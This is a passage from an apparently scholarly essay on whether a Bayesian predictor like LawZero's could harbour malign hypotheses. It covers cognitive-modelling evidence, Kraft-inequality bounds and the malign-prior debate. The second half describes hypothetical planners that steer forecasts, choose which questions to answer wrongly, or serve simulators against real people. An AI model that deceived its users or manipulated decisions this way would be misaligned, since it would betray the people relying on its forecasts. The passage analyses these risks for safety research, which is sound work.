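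More important for premise 1, the theorem shows that a universal class is sufficient, but not that one is necessary. The same guarantee holds for any class that contains the true process, as long as that process has some prior weight. If parents drew sentences at random from a mildly context-sensitive grammar with a probability attached to each rule, the class of all such grammars would also be sufficient. But parents choose what to say partly for its effect on the child, so a full account of their sentences has to explain those choices as well as syntax.

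### Small networks and simple choices

Psychologists usually study choice in tasks so simple that they can record every input. In a typical "bandit" task, named after slot machines, a participant repeatedly picks one of a few options, each of which pays out with a probability the participant must learn. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) asked how small a model could be and still predict such choices. Their recurrent networks carry a few numbers from one trial to the next, update them after each reward, and use them to predict how likely the participant is to pick each option. Each number is the output of one unit.

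The study used six tasks and eight datasets. In the experiments on monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four units predicted behaviour as well as larger ones. The three human tasks had 1,010, 918 and 1,961 participants, who made 150 to 200 choices each. The best networks for these tasks had 5 to 20 units, and networks with up to 50 units gave similar results. In every task, the networks predicted behaviour better than established models with the same number of changing variables, including models of learning by reward.

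These are very small classes. If each unit stores 16 bits, a 20-unit network reduces everything that has happened to a participant so far to 320 bits. The networks also fitted simulated agents' choices as closely as the models that had generated those choices did, so they can imitate several kinds of strategy.

One of the human tasks, the two-stage task, involves a little planning. A first choice usually leads to one of two further choices and occasionally to the other. A participant who plans takes these odds into account, while one who merely repeats rewarded actions doesn't. Li and colleagues also trained an artificial agent to earn as much reward as possible in a version of this task. Earlier researchers had taken such agents' behaviour as a sign that they planned using a model of the task. The way the agent's preferences changed suggested something simpler, resembling a Bayesian learner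 that tracks a single variable, so behaviour that looks like planning in a small task doesn't always need a planner to explain it.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to people in general. First, the small networks that modelled people did not learn from each person's choices alone. A larger "teacher" network learned from all the participants, and each small network then copied its probabilities for one person. In one mouse, this method cut the number of trials needed to beat the older models from 3,000 to 350. The small class could therefore express the behaviour, but finding the right member took help from a larger model. Second, the tasks were simple, and Li and colleagues say they would expect few variables in such tasks, at least in the animal versions with a single two-way choice.

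### One model for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the opposite approach and used one large model for many tasks. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 psychological experiments in words and includes 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. They built their model, Centaur, by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 to predict these choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They used data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment for training and tested Centaur on the rest.

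Researchers compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They also tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. One changed the story in a familiar two-stage task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option bandit task, and a third used logical reasoning questions from law school admission tests.

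| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The figures are average losses per response, so lower is better. For new participants, Centaur assigned a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.64 to the choices people made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It predicted responses better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model for comparison. The specialised model for the third-option task had learned from a two-option experiment, and its loss of 0.98 was little better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly among three options. In logical reasoning, where people answered law school questions, Centaur's typical probability was only 0.19. Even allowing for differences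 in the number of possible answers, these responses were much harder to predict than choices between slot machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a good score of this kind can mislead. For example, someone might learn that the first of two options pays better, then switch a few trials after the odds reverse. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is right about nearly all of her choices and misses only the switch. But when the rule generates choices by itself, it tends to stay with the first option long after the reversal.

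They therefore fed Centaur's own choices back to it. In a task with one reversal after fifty trials, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama but adapted less well when it ran on its own choices, and in some runs never adapted. The comparison data in this test came from a simulated learner, not from people. In another task, people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce that difference. It also made more errors than people in a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning, a task outside its training set.

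Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite, that Centaur explores much as people do in the task with one or six choices. Its average reward was 54.12, against 52.78 for people, and it did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed as the trials ran out, and a simulated participant can match the human average reward while exploring at the wrong times. But human-like exploration is hard to reconcile with no effect of the number of choices left, so the disagreement remains.

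Others doubt that Centaur uses the descriptions of the experiments. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on the four tasks it predicts best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four without the instructions, and also with instructions always to answer J. Given only the sequence of past choices, it still beat them on two. It scored best with the original text, so it made some use of the content, but habits such as repeating or alternating choices explain a good deal of its success.

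*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) is more favourable. It removed instructions, stimuli, feedback and past choices in turn across 32 experiments, and concluded that models of this type do use the information the experiments provide. It also found that model size doesn't limit prediction within Psych-101, and that larger models had an advantage only outside it. Binz and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which did well close to its training data and less well further away.

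For premise 1, this suggests that modest models can fit the laboratory data and that extra capacity helps when the situation changes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some evidence that what Centaur has learned carries over. AI agents used Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, with about 96 trials per participant. Theories based on these simulated data could also generalise to people when tested on ten human experiments that the agents had not used.

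### What a theory explains and what it rules out

The economist Drew Fudenberg and several co-authors proposed two measures that help to interpret such scores. Completeness compares a theory's improvement over a naive rule with the largest improvement possible:

completeness = (naive loss − theory's loss) / (naive loss − lowest achievable loss)

In the magic-carpet experiment, every choice is between two options, so guessing evenly gives a loss of 0.693. If Centaur's 0.51 is close to the lowest achievable loss, the specialised model has a completeness of 0.083/0.183, meaning it explains about 45 per cent of what is predictable. But nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. A better predictor might reach 0.45, which would lower the specialised model's completeness to 34 per cent. *Small Foundation Models* proposes using models like Centaur to estimate the noise ceiling, with the reservation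 that the estimate holds only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

A theory can also achieve high completeness because it would fit anything. Restrictiveness tests for this by inventing data. The researcher generates many random patterns of behaviour, fits the theory to each, and measures how much error remains:

restrictiveness = average error of the fitted theory / average error of the naive rule

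Both averages are taken over the random patterns, and error is measured as the excess over the lowest achievable error. A theory that fits every pattern perfectly scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 1. The most informative theories are both complete and restrictive, meaning that they fit human behaviour well and most other patterns badly.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, make a similar criticism of Centaur without using the measure. They compare it with Soar and ACT-R, two long-established attempts to describe human thinking as a single system of memory and rules. No serious theory of this kind allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long word lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern from data that contained it. Orr and colleagues think it could model almost any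 regular data, human or not. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also object that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking and responds to absurd instructions in ways no person would.

Binz and colleagues, however, found that Centaur correctly predicted people's responses in economic games 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matching statistics only 35 per cent of the time. This shows that the trained Centaur is tuned to human behaviour, but Orr and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the same network could have learned from other data. In Bayesian terms, the trained model is a single hypothesis from the class of all the network's possible parameter settings, and a very permissive class can contain a restrictive hypothesis.

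A universal class has a restrictiveness of 0, because for any finite set of data it contains a table that reproduces the data exactly. A simplicity prior partly substitutes for restrictions by giving little weight to most odd patterns, which take many bits to describe. But those patterns stay in the class, and so do the forecasts of the steering hypothesis. To exclude those forecasts, a class has to rule out some patterns entirely.

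Neither measure tests how a model produces its outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks like a person from one that doesn't. This is a serious defect for cognitive scientists, who want to know how people think. But it may be useful to a designer who wants to keep planners out of a model class, because it leaves open the possibility that something other than a planner could produce the same predictions.

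### Text that contains reasoning

That opportunity narrows when the data include reasoning. For example, a page of working might show someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers and writing down the result. A predictor that can't multiply can estimate the first few digits of the answer and work out the last one or two. It must guess the other fifteen or so, losing about 3.3 bits on each, or about 50 bits in total. A predictor that can multiply loses almost nothing if the writer is careful. The multiplication procedure fits on a page, whereas a table of answers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, one for every pair of ten-digit numbers.

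Predicting people's arithmetic mistakes takes more than arithmetic. When a writer forgets to carry a digit, his wrong answer depends on the method he used and where he made the error. To predict it best, a model needs the correct procedure and some account of how this writer departs from it.

The same is true of mathematical proofs, except that nobody has a page-long procedure for finding proofs in general. The next line of a proof depends on how the rest of the argument will go. A model that has learned the conventions of mathematical writing can predict words such as "hence" and "without loss of generality", but to predict the step that makes the proof work, it has to find that step or recognise it from something similar. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason for their design. A neural network can estimate directly how likely a conjecture is to be true, but the system may become more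 confident if it first sketches a proof and then judges the sketch. The sketch is a hidden cause in the system's explanation of the data, and the system has to do some mathematics to produce it.

Predicting chess commentary can require planning. Suppose a commentator writes that White can't take the rook because of a forced mate. With about thirty legal moves in each position, three moves by each side can unfold in about 730 million ways, too many for her to check. She may recognise the pattern from other games, and a predictor could do the same. In an unfamiliar position, she has to look ahead, and a predictor that never does so will sometimes miss what she sees. If she consults a chess engine, her comment also depends on the engine's search, and a predictor that models only how people look ahead will miss moves that no person would have found.

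Institutions further extend the range of computation that a model must explain. A company's sealed bid for a building contract might depend on a spreadsheet of costs, a lawyer's reading of the tender and a director's guess about a rival's bid. Explaining the bid means accounting for calculation, interpretation and a plan that anticipates a rival's plan. Some institutional output is purely procedural, such as a tax bill that follows from a return and the tax code. Alan Turing modelled his machines on a clerk who works through instructions with pencil and paper, so an office with enough clerks, paper and time could carry out any program. Human institutions can therefore produce any kind of computation, though only in limited amounts.

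If the data includes text written by language models, a predictor also has to account for those models' computation. To come close to the lowest achievable loss on text written by Llama 3.1, it must give each possible next word nearly the same probability as Llama does. It could include Llama itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A shorter description might specify the training data and method, but the predictor would then have to repeat the training. A smaller network could imitate the text with some excess loss. In each case, the predictor doesn't need to predict the random draw that picks each word from Llama's probabilities, because that draw is part of the noise.

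The simulated experiments in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* produced theories whose text is far removed from simple human behaviour. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with up to 8,096 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per response, and Centaur made the simulated participants' choices. To explain one of the resulting theories, a predictor would have to account for Gemini's reasoning and the roughly 120,000 choices that Centaur made. It would not be enough to know that people decided to do the study or that people produced the text from which both models learned.

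Text written by AI systems makes it difficult to set a limit on the model class in advance. A class large enough for all human writing may be too small for the output of an AI system that runs longer searches than any person could. A class that contains only programs smaller than the predictor will also exclude any new AI system that is as large as the predictor or larger.

### LawZero's choice of class

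The researchers at LawZero avoid setting a limit by letting causal models be programs of any length. Their requirement that at least one of these models be correct is demanding because of what Bengio and colleagues mean by "correct". Start with the prior over everything that could happen, and suppose that one particular causal model holds. If the resulting probabilities are exactly the true ones, the model is correct. In symbols, for a causal model W and the true distribution P*,

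P₀( · | W) = P*( · )

Every causal model in the class also has a prior probability above zero, so a correct model can always gain weight from data. The true distribution covers both which observations enter the dataset and their contents. Since people decide what to write down, publish and keep, explaining even a dataset of physical measurements would require some account of human choices.

Bengio and colleagues conclude from the Church–Turing thesis that their language can express every known scientific model. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model class contains the truth, because the thesis is only about step-by-step procedures. The thesis doesn't imply that the world, including its people, follows probabilities that a program could compute. That is a claim about physics, which most scientists would probably accept as a working assumption.

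Known scientific models are approximations. A model of a labour market or a family quarrel can be useful even when it is far from exact, so a model class can include thousands of useful models without including an exact one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior can be mistaken if the class is misspecified, and they state their safety guarantee relative to the posterior, not to the truth. The requirement that the class include an exact model matters mainly to their argument for accuracy.

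Bengio and colleagues also require causes to come before effects in their model class, in addition to the two rules about published forecasts and future variables described earlier. They expect to eventually need a more general way of expressing causal models that handles constraints and abstraction better. The class is therefore not strictly universal, although none of these restrictions limits how much computation an explanation can contain.

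### Universal, or large but bounded

No amount of human data could show that a model class must be universal. A finite table can reproduce any finite record, and the people and machines that produced the record used finite time and memory. A class of all programs up to some length and running time would contain every process that produced the record, provided those limits were high enough. With a universal class, nobody needs to know how high the limits must be.

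Even large datasets can provide little evidence about the upper end. Suppose the true process takes a million bits to describe, and a small class contains a 1,000-bit hypothesis that falls short of the truth by 0.01 bits per choice. A learner with the small class is guaranteed an expected excess of at most 1,000 bits plus 0.01 bits per choice, while the guarantee for the true hypothesis is a million bits. The small class has the better guarantee until there are about 100 million choices, more than nine times as many as in Psych-101. A larger class would do the learner little harm, because the learner could still use the short hypothesis. But an experimenter with ten million choices would see little sign that the million-bit hypothesis was needed.

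The strongest support for a small class comes from the bandit tasks, in which up to 20 units are enough. Mildly context-sensitive grammars are also small, but they explain only which sentences are possible. Centaur covers many more situations with a fixed number of parameters, but its poor results on logical reasoning and in free-running simulations leave much unexplained. For open-ended text, the case for a rich class is based more on examples such as multiplication and chess than on measurements. It is still a good case because the examples show exactly which computation a small class would lack and how many bits of loss this would add.

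Shieber's refusal to limit the number of embedded clauses gives another reason to prefer general programs. A rule for matching nouns with verbs is shorter without a limit than with one, and it will still work if a speaker embeds one more clause than any speaker in the data. The same is true of a rule for multiplication. A designer can therefore allow general rules and limit the time and memory available to run them, which is close to what Shieber proposed for grammar.

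Premise 1 is therefore too strong if taken literally. A large class with limits could explain everything that people, institutions and present AI systems have produced, if its designer sets the limits high enough. But this barely weakens the argument for malign hypotheses. A class that can explain a commentator with a chess engine already contains a program that compares moves by their consequences, and that program can also serve as the planner in the steering hypothesis. Whether a limit on running time could stop the planner from searching through forecasts while still allowing it to search through chess moves is a question about computation. A predictor that only has to forecast choices between slot machines could avoid the problem by using a 20-unit network, which has little room for a model of its user. LawZero's predictor can't use such a small network because it has to explain what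 people write.

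## How much weight malign hypotheses would receive

A class that can explain a commentator with a chess engine also contains the steering hypothesis for the shop. But the shop's owner would have no reason to care if that hypothesis held only a billionth of the weight. In a Bayesian average, each hypothesis moves the forecast only in proportion to its weight. Premise 4, that containing malign hypotheses is enough to make predictions unsafe, is therefore false as stated for such an average. A defender of the premise has to show that malign hypotheses would dominate, or at least hold enough weight to change a decision.

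### The odds in bits

Let g be the intended hypothesis and m a malign one, and write ℓ for description length. With a simplicity prior, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them as a ratio of priors times a ratio of likelihoods:

P(m | data) / P(g | data) = 2^(ℓ(g) − ℓ(m)) × P(data | m) / P(data | g)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

lead of m over g, in bits = [ℓ(g) − ℓ(m)] + [loss of g − loss of m]

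A lead of 10 bits means odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of m, and a lead of −10 bits means the same odds against it. If m is 15 bits longer than g and has lost 5 more bits on past data, its lead is −20 bits, so it has about a millionth of g's weight.

To do better than that, m could be only slightly longer than g and fit the data equally well, or it could be shorter than g. It could also fit the data better than g, but if g is the true process, this can happen only by luck.

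### A planner added to a good predictor

The steering hypothesis h is a good predictor with something added. Bengio and colleagues replied that such additions lower the prior, with ten extra bits cutting it by a factor of 1,024. The world model in their 2025 design consists of causal variables with few direct causes each, and an agent with goals would need extra code in those causal mechanisms, probably far more than ten bits. They also expect the extra code to spoil some predictions about real data, so the hypothesis would face a "double penalty" of a lower prior and a worse fit to the data.

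The penalty for worse fit does not apply to h, which matches g exactly until the owner starts to follow the forecasts. The second bracket is therefore zero, however long the sales record. Their argument that planning would use up scarce computation supports limiting running time, but it doesn't help here because the exact posterior does not depend on how much computation a hypothesis uses.

The penalty for length is real but hard to estimate. The customer hypothesis already includes a routine that compares options, because some households compare the shop's price with the supermarket's. To use that routine for steering, h needs only a reference to it. Suppose the code of g has 1,024 named routines and quantities, so that each reference takes ten bits. Then h needs 50 bits for five references: the comparison routine, the model of the owner, the size of his order, his past orders, and the past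 forecasts. The last two are for testing whether he is following the forecasts. The number of days to check and the instructions that join the parts might take another 20 bits.

An addition of 70 bits leaves h with about one part in 10²¹ of g's weight. That penalty is enormous, even though sharing code avoids writing a planner from scratch, which could have taken thousands of bits. The addition would be about as long in plain English, which LawZero's language for theories allows. With a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely words, each word takes ten bits, so the seven words "Raise his orders once he trusts you" take 70.

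But h is only one of many possible additions. Others describe agents that wait for ten days of obedience instead of seven, or that want small orders or more rye. If there were 2⁷⁰ such additions, each 70 bits long, their combined weight would equal g's. The odds for a single malign hypothesis therefore don't determine how much weight malign hypotheses would receive in total.

### All the additions together

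A result from coding theory limits the total. A computer that reads a program bit by bit has to know where the program ends, and the usual solution is to require that no program is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. For any set of programs that meets this requirement, Kraft's inequality holds:

Σ 2^−ℓ ≤ 1

We can see why by generating bits with tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular program of length ℓ is 2^−ℓ. No program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can't begin with two different programs, and the chances therefore add up to at most one.

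Every addition to g can take the same form. It opens with a wrapper of c bits, which tells the computer that a predictor and a change to its output will follow. Then comes g. Last come the details d, which give the trigger, the goal and everything else that distinguishes one addition from another. The total prior weight of all the additions is

Σ 2^−(c + ℓ(g) + ℓ(d)) = 2^−c × 2^−ℓ(g) × Σ 2^−ℓ(d) ≤ 2^−c × 2^−ℓ(g)

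where the sums run over all possible details. All the additions together therefore hold at most 2^−c of the weight of g.

This argument covers shared code as well as numbers. The computer has already read g when it reaches the details, so the details can refer to g's planner in as few bits as the language allows. But however short the references are, the weights of all possible details can't sum to more than one, because shortening some details leaves less room for others. The same ratio holds for every good predictor in the class, so the additions to all of them hold at most 2^−c of the predictors' combined weight. Additions to programs that already have an addition add at most another 2^−2c, which hardly matters unless c is tiny.

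This statement about priors also holds for the posterior as long as the additions have not fitted the data better than g. If g is the true process, some additions may fit better for a while by luck, but by Ville's inequality, the probability that their total odds relative to g ever grow by a factor of k is at most 1/k. With a ten-bit wrapper, the additions therefore have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever matching g's posterior weight.

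In the shop example, the owner has begun to follow the forecasts by day 61. Suppose the class contains only g, which forecasts 40 loaves for that day, and its additions, which all forecast 50.

| Length of wrapper | Largest possible share of the additions | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 33.3% | 43.3 |
| 3 bits | 11.1% | 41.1 |
| 10 bits | 0.098% | 40.01 |
| 20 bits | 0.0001% | 40.00001 |

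These are worst cases. Most possible additions are not malign, and many have already failed, such as one that reports 50 every Tuesday.

The ten bits in Bengio and colleagues' reply count the instructions for one agent, whereas the ten bits in the table are a value of c, which counts only the part that all the additions share. A 70-bit addition might begin with a shared wrapper of only ten bits. In that case, we can safely conclude only that such additions together hold less than a thousandth of g's weight, not that they hold as little as one part in 10²¹.

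A weight of a thousandth on malign hypotheses would still be small enough for many purposes, including most of what a guardrail does. If malign hypotheses with a share of 0.098 per cent all predict that a dangerous action is harmless, they can lower a 10 per cent estimate of harm only to 9.99 per cent. They can raise an estimate by more, from zero to 0.098 per cent, which would make a guardrail with a threshold of one in ten thousand block safe actions.

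The bound has two weaknesses. First, c depends on the language. If every program in the language comes with a slot for corrections to its output, the wrapper takes almost no bits and the inequality gives little protection. Second, the bound covers only malign hypotheses that contain a good predictor and change its output. A program that makes the same forecasts another way might be shorter than g.

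### A short universe with agents in it

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu considers the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complicated than one that doesn't, which is the Kraft argument in words. He replies that the malign part isn't written into the program. In the programs that Paul Christiano described, the planners evolve inside a simulated universe. The program contains only the laws of that universe and an instruction to print whatever appears at a certain spot, which the inhabitants may learn to control, so it needs no bits to specify a planner or a goal.

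Xu estimates the length of such a program from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have written it in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest, which a friend told him holds about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 for the instruction to read a certain cell every so many steps. He rounds the total to 16 bytes and gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.

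The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. As evidence, Xu cites a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and, in a variant of the game, a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself. Both are far from intelligent life, and he says he is not an expert.

The intended hypothesis may also begin with a short universe, namely ours. It then has to locate the data, which for the shop's till means picking out a galaxy, a planet, a street and a year. The agents' program has no need of such an address, because the agents can find the till by reasoning about other universes. They do have to divide their influence among all the data they would like to control, and this division lowers the probability they give to any particular data. The comparison becomes:

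lead of the agents' program = [our physics + address of the data] − [their physics + address of a spot they control + dilution]

Dilution is the number of bits the agents lose by spreading their influence over many targets. Suppose the two sets of laws are equally long, the till's address takes 200 bits, the spot takes 100, and the agents devote about one part in 10¹⁸ of their influence to this till, a dilution of 60 bits. Their program then leads by 40 bits, and the odds are about a trillion to one in its favour. If the spot takes 160 bits instead, their program trails by 20 bits and has about a millionth of the intended hypothesis's weight. The two cases differ by only 7.5 bytes, while Xu's own range for the agents' universe is 990 bytes wide. Estimates this rough can't establish that agents dominate, though the argument shows that they could.

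In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argues that dilution would be lower than it looks because the agents would choose their targets. They would sample civilisations, find the data on which those civilisations use a universal prior, and favour cases where the agents' own universe has a short description in the prior's language and where a corrupted forecast would be worth most to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, which saves the agents 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves ten more. A hypothesis that treats every place in the universe alike gets neither saving.

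On this account, a bakery is fairly safe, since nobody in another universe has much reason to care how many loaves it orders. A guardrail that decides what a powerful AI system may do is a much more attractive target. Xu allows that some agents might simply like to predict well, and he is unsure whether that would be malign.

Another of Xu's arguments seems weaker, because it relies on the total length of programs when only the difference in length between hypotheses affects the odds. Xu argues that anyone who uses the prior for an important decision will have data that show this, and estimates this information at a megabyte or more. The programs that fit the data would then be at least a million bytes long, so the few hundred bytes that describe a universe with agents would hardly matter. But the intended hypothesis also has to produce that megabyte, and it too can do so by running the laws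 of physics. Xu concedes that the argument may reason in the wrong order.

### Could the agents do it?

Michael Cohen's chief objection is that the inhabitants can't know which features of their world the program prints. Xu discusses two related difficulties. The first is that a program that reads a cell from the first moment will print a long stretch of output before any life exists to control it. Christiano answers that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, because it also has to begin reading at a particular late moment. A large number can have a short description, so specifying a late start need not take many bits. The second difficulty is that a cell the program reads at every step may change faster than any machine could control it. The agents could compute their forecasts first and broadcast them later, or settle for the simplest spot they can control.

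The agents could also write the same message in many places at once. This partly answers Cohen, because not knowing the right spot then requires more effort from the agents, not more bits. The answer is only partial because some candidate spots will be out of reach and others will need conflicting contents.

Rival agents might cancel each other out. Xu replies that weight falls so steeply with a hypothesis's length that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any decision. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gains, though this would require a good deal of coordination between civilisations that never communicate.

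A more damaging objection is that the agents have little weight in any prior that people can use in practice. They can affect the exact universal prior, but nobody uses it, because no computer can calculate it. The agents live inside a program, so they can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate only people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute has to deliver forecasts in reasonable time, so it will give little weight to a program that runs a whole universe for billions of years before it prints anything useful.

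Agents who simulate the predictor they want to influence also face a delay. If the predictor runs their universe as one of its programs, a full simulation of the predictor contains a simulation of the agents. This inner copy always runs behind the original. By the time it reaches the moment when the predictor reads the agents' output, that moment may be far in the agents' past.

One reply is that influence doesn't require a perfect simulation. A consultant competing for a minister's trust can guess which signs of competence the minister looks for without replicating the ministry. Agents might likewise work out roughly who uses which predictor and when. But each rough guess spreads their influence over more possibilities, which dilutes it further, so the reply shows at most that they could have some influence, not that they would have much.

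For systems that people could build, this objection seems largely right about whole universes. Xu accepts that the difficulty of computing the prior may make the problem irrelevant in practice, although he notes that Christiano has made a similar argument about the implicit prior of neural networks. In a comment on Xu's post, Christiano writes that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, and he thinks designers should avoid that situation for other reasons. Others accept the argument but don't consider it a serious problem. abramdemski's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, lists ten posts, including Charlie Steiner's "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

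### An attack or a correct inference

If agents in simpler universes really do run many copies of a predictor's data, a predictor that takes this into account might only be reasoning well. The hypotheses called "malign" would then be true but unwelcome to the designer, and the prior would not be at fault.

In a review under Xu's post, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy tells a story that makes the predictor's reasoning sympathetic. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It wonders why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a patch of sea. The best explanation it can find is that somebody is simulating its exact point of view, so it tries to please the simulators instead of the wizards.

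Kosoy argues that malign simulation hypotheses could gain significant weight under only three conditions: the learner prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason well enough to work out what simulators would want. The second condition, which she calls cartesian, contributes most to the problem because it means the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify which observer in the world the learner is. The simulation hypothesis needs fewer bits for this, because simulators who want to influence decisions would concentrate on the observer who makes them.

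Some of that saving comes from a flaw in the prior rather than from evidence. A person reading a till receipt assumes that a device recorded the sale, but a universal prior initially treats the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as an equally likely source of the data. The intended hypothesis needs extra information to rule these out. Simulators would ignore sources like a cloud of dust, so the simulation hypothesis needs little of that information. The predictor therefore overestimates the chance that it is in a simulation, even by the standards of someone who takes simulations seriously.

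Kosoy has proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a form of inference that has no separate rule for locating the observer. She says malign hypotheses would remain but lose their "astronomical advantage". Christiano agrees that this removes one of their advantages but doubts that it removes the problem, because malign agents would still gain by concentrating on important decisions.

Even a flawless inference could harm the people who rely on it. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) imagines an oracle that hands a planet over to aliens because it believes it is in a simulation meant to influence oracles. A poor farmer on that planet asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail if they only wanted to influence an oracle. Matolcsi argues that the probability of being in a particular kind of simulation can be very different for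 an AI system and for the people around it.

The oracle and the farmer can both be right about whether they are in a simulation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that simulators copy the oracle's data a million times and simulate no farmers. Of the 1,000,001 oracles with these data, only one is outside a simulation, so each is right to think that it is probably inside one. Every farmer is real, and wants to know what will happen on his planet, but the oracle predicts what its simulators will do next. For safety, it makes little difference whether the simulators have attacked the oracle or the oracle has reasoned correctly, because either way the forecasts serve the simulators' ends and harm the farmer.

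### What the error bound allows

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in his review of Xu's post that enough data would remove the problem. A universal predictor eventually predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents who use their influence make worse forecasts than the true hypothesis, so they lose that influence. Wentworth relies on the guarantee from the market stall example, where a learner's total excess loss was at most the description length of the true hypothesis.

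The guarantee also limits the number of mistakes. If the true hypothesis g gives probability 1 to everything that happens, the learner's total loss is at most ℓ(g) bits. Any forecast that gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less loses at least one bit, so there can be at most ℓ(g) such forecasts, however long the learner runs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the same limit for a deterministic sequence and point out that there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors if the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits.

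The process that generates human data could take a million bits to describe, which would allow up to a million wrong forecasts. A predictor that answers a billion questions a year would still be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time in its first year. That would be excellent if the errors fell at random, but a planning agent can choose which questions to get wrong.

The odds formula shows how many errors a planner could make before losing its lead. Suppose the agents' program leads the intended hypothesis by 40 bits, and the intended hypothesis is certain and correct every time. If the agents give the actual outcome a probability of 1/1,024 whenever they mislead, each deception reduces their lead by ten bits, so they can control four forecasts almost completely before the two hypotheses are level. If they instead give the actual outcome a probability of one quarter, each deception reduces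 the lead by two bits, and they can mislead twenty times. A planner added to a good predictor has no such margin, because it starts behind.

Christiano answers Wentworth by pointing to important decisions whose results nobody observes. Agents who can recognise such decisions could mislead only there, and their hypothesis would lose no weight for it. For example, a shop owner who closes on a holiday because of a forecast of low sales will never find out how many loaves he would have sold.

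Wentworth replies that it would be enough to know the right answers for every class of question that a malign agent could recognise, and to include such questions in the training data. The results would not need to arrive afterwards. Christiano adds that the designers must also be able to find the relevant questions in advance, because otherwise they may first discover them through an irreversible mistake. The guarantee is very useful for weather forecasts and bread orders, where the right answers arrive daily and mistakes do little harm, but it is of very little use for a question that somebody asks once and acts on irreversibly.

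Wentworth also notes that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world whose events depend on the output of an uncomputable predictor is not computable. The shop's orders depend on its forecasts, so an exact universal predictor in that shop would have no guarantee. He takes this as a sign that malign agents are a symptom of a more general problem, the lack of a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict. He expects malign agents to disappear once researchers solve that problem. Christiano says he has no clear picture of how that would happen.

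### The choice of language

All these lengths depend on the programming language. The usual defence is that changing the language changes them by at most the length of an interpreter, and so changes the limit on errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter accept this but show that it rules out little.

One of their lemmas says that a universal prior remains universal when somebody mixes it with any particular computable hypothesis. In their notation, if ξ is the forecast from a universal prior and ρ is the hypothesis, then

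ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also the forecast from a universal prior, for any fractions q above zero and q′ that together come to at most one. Let ρ be the steering hypothesis, and set q to 0.01 and q′ to 0.99. The new prior gives the steering hypothesis 99 per cent of the weight before any data arrive. Every other hypothesis keeps a hundredth of what it had, which is equivalent to making it log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, longer.

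If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, the limit on total error rises from 1,000 bits to 1,006.6, so by that standard the two priors are practically the same. But under the new prior, the steering hypothesis starts with a lead of more than 1,000 bits over the truth. A planner with that lead could mislead the owner about a hundred times, losing ten bits of the lead each time. The error bound therefore doesn't protect against a bad choice of language. The Kraft bound doesn't help either, because this prior in effect gives h a very short name.

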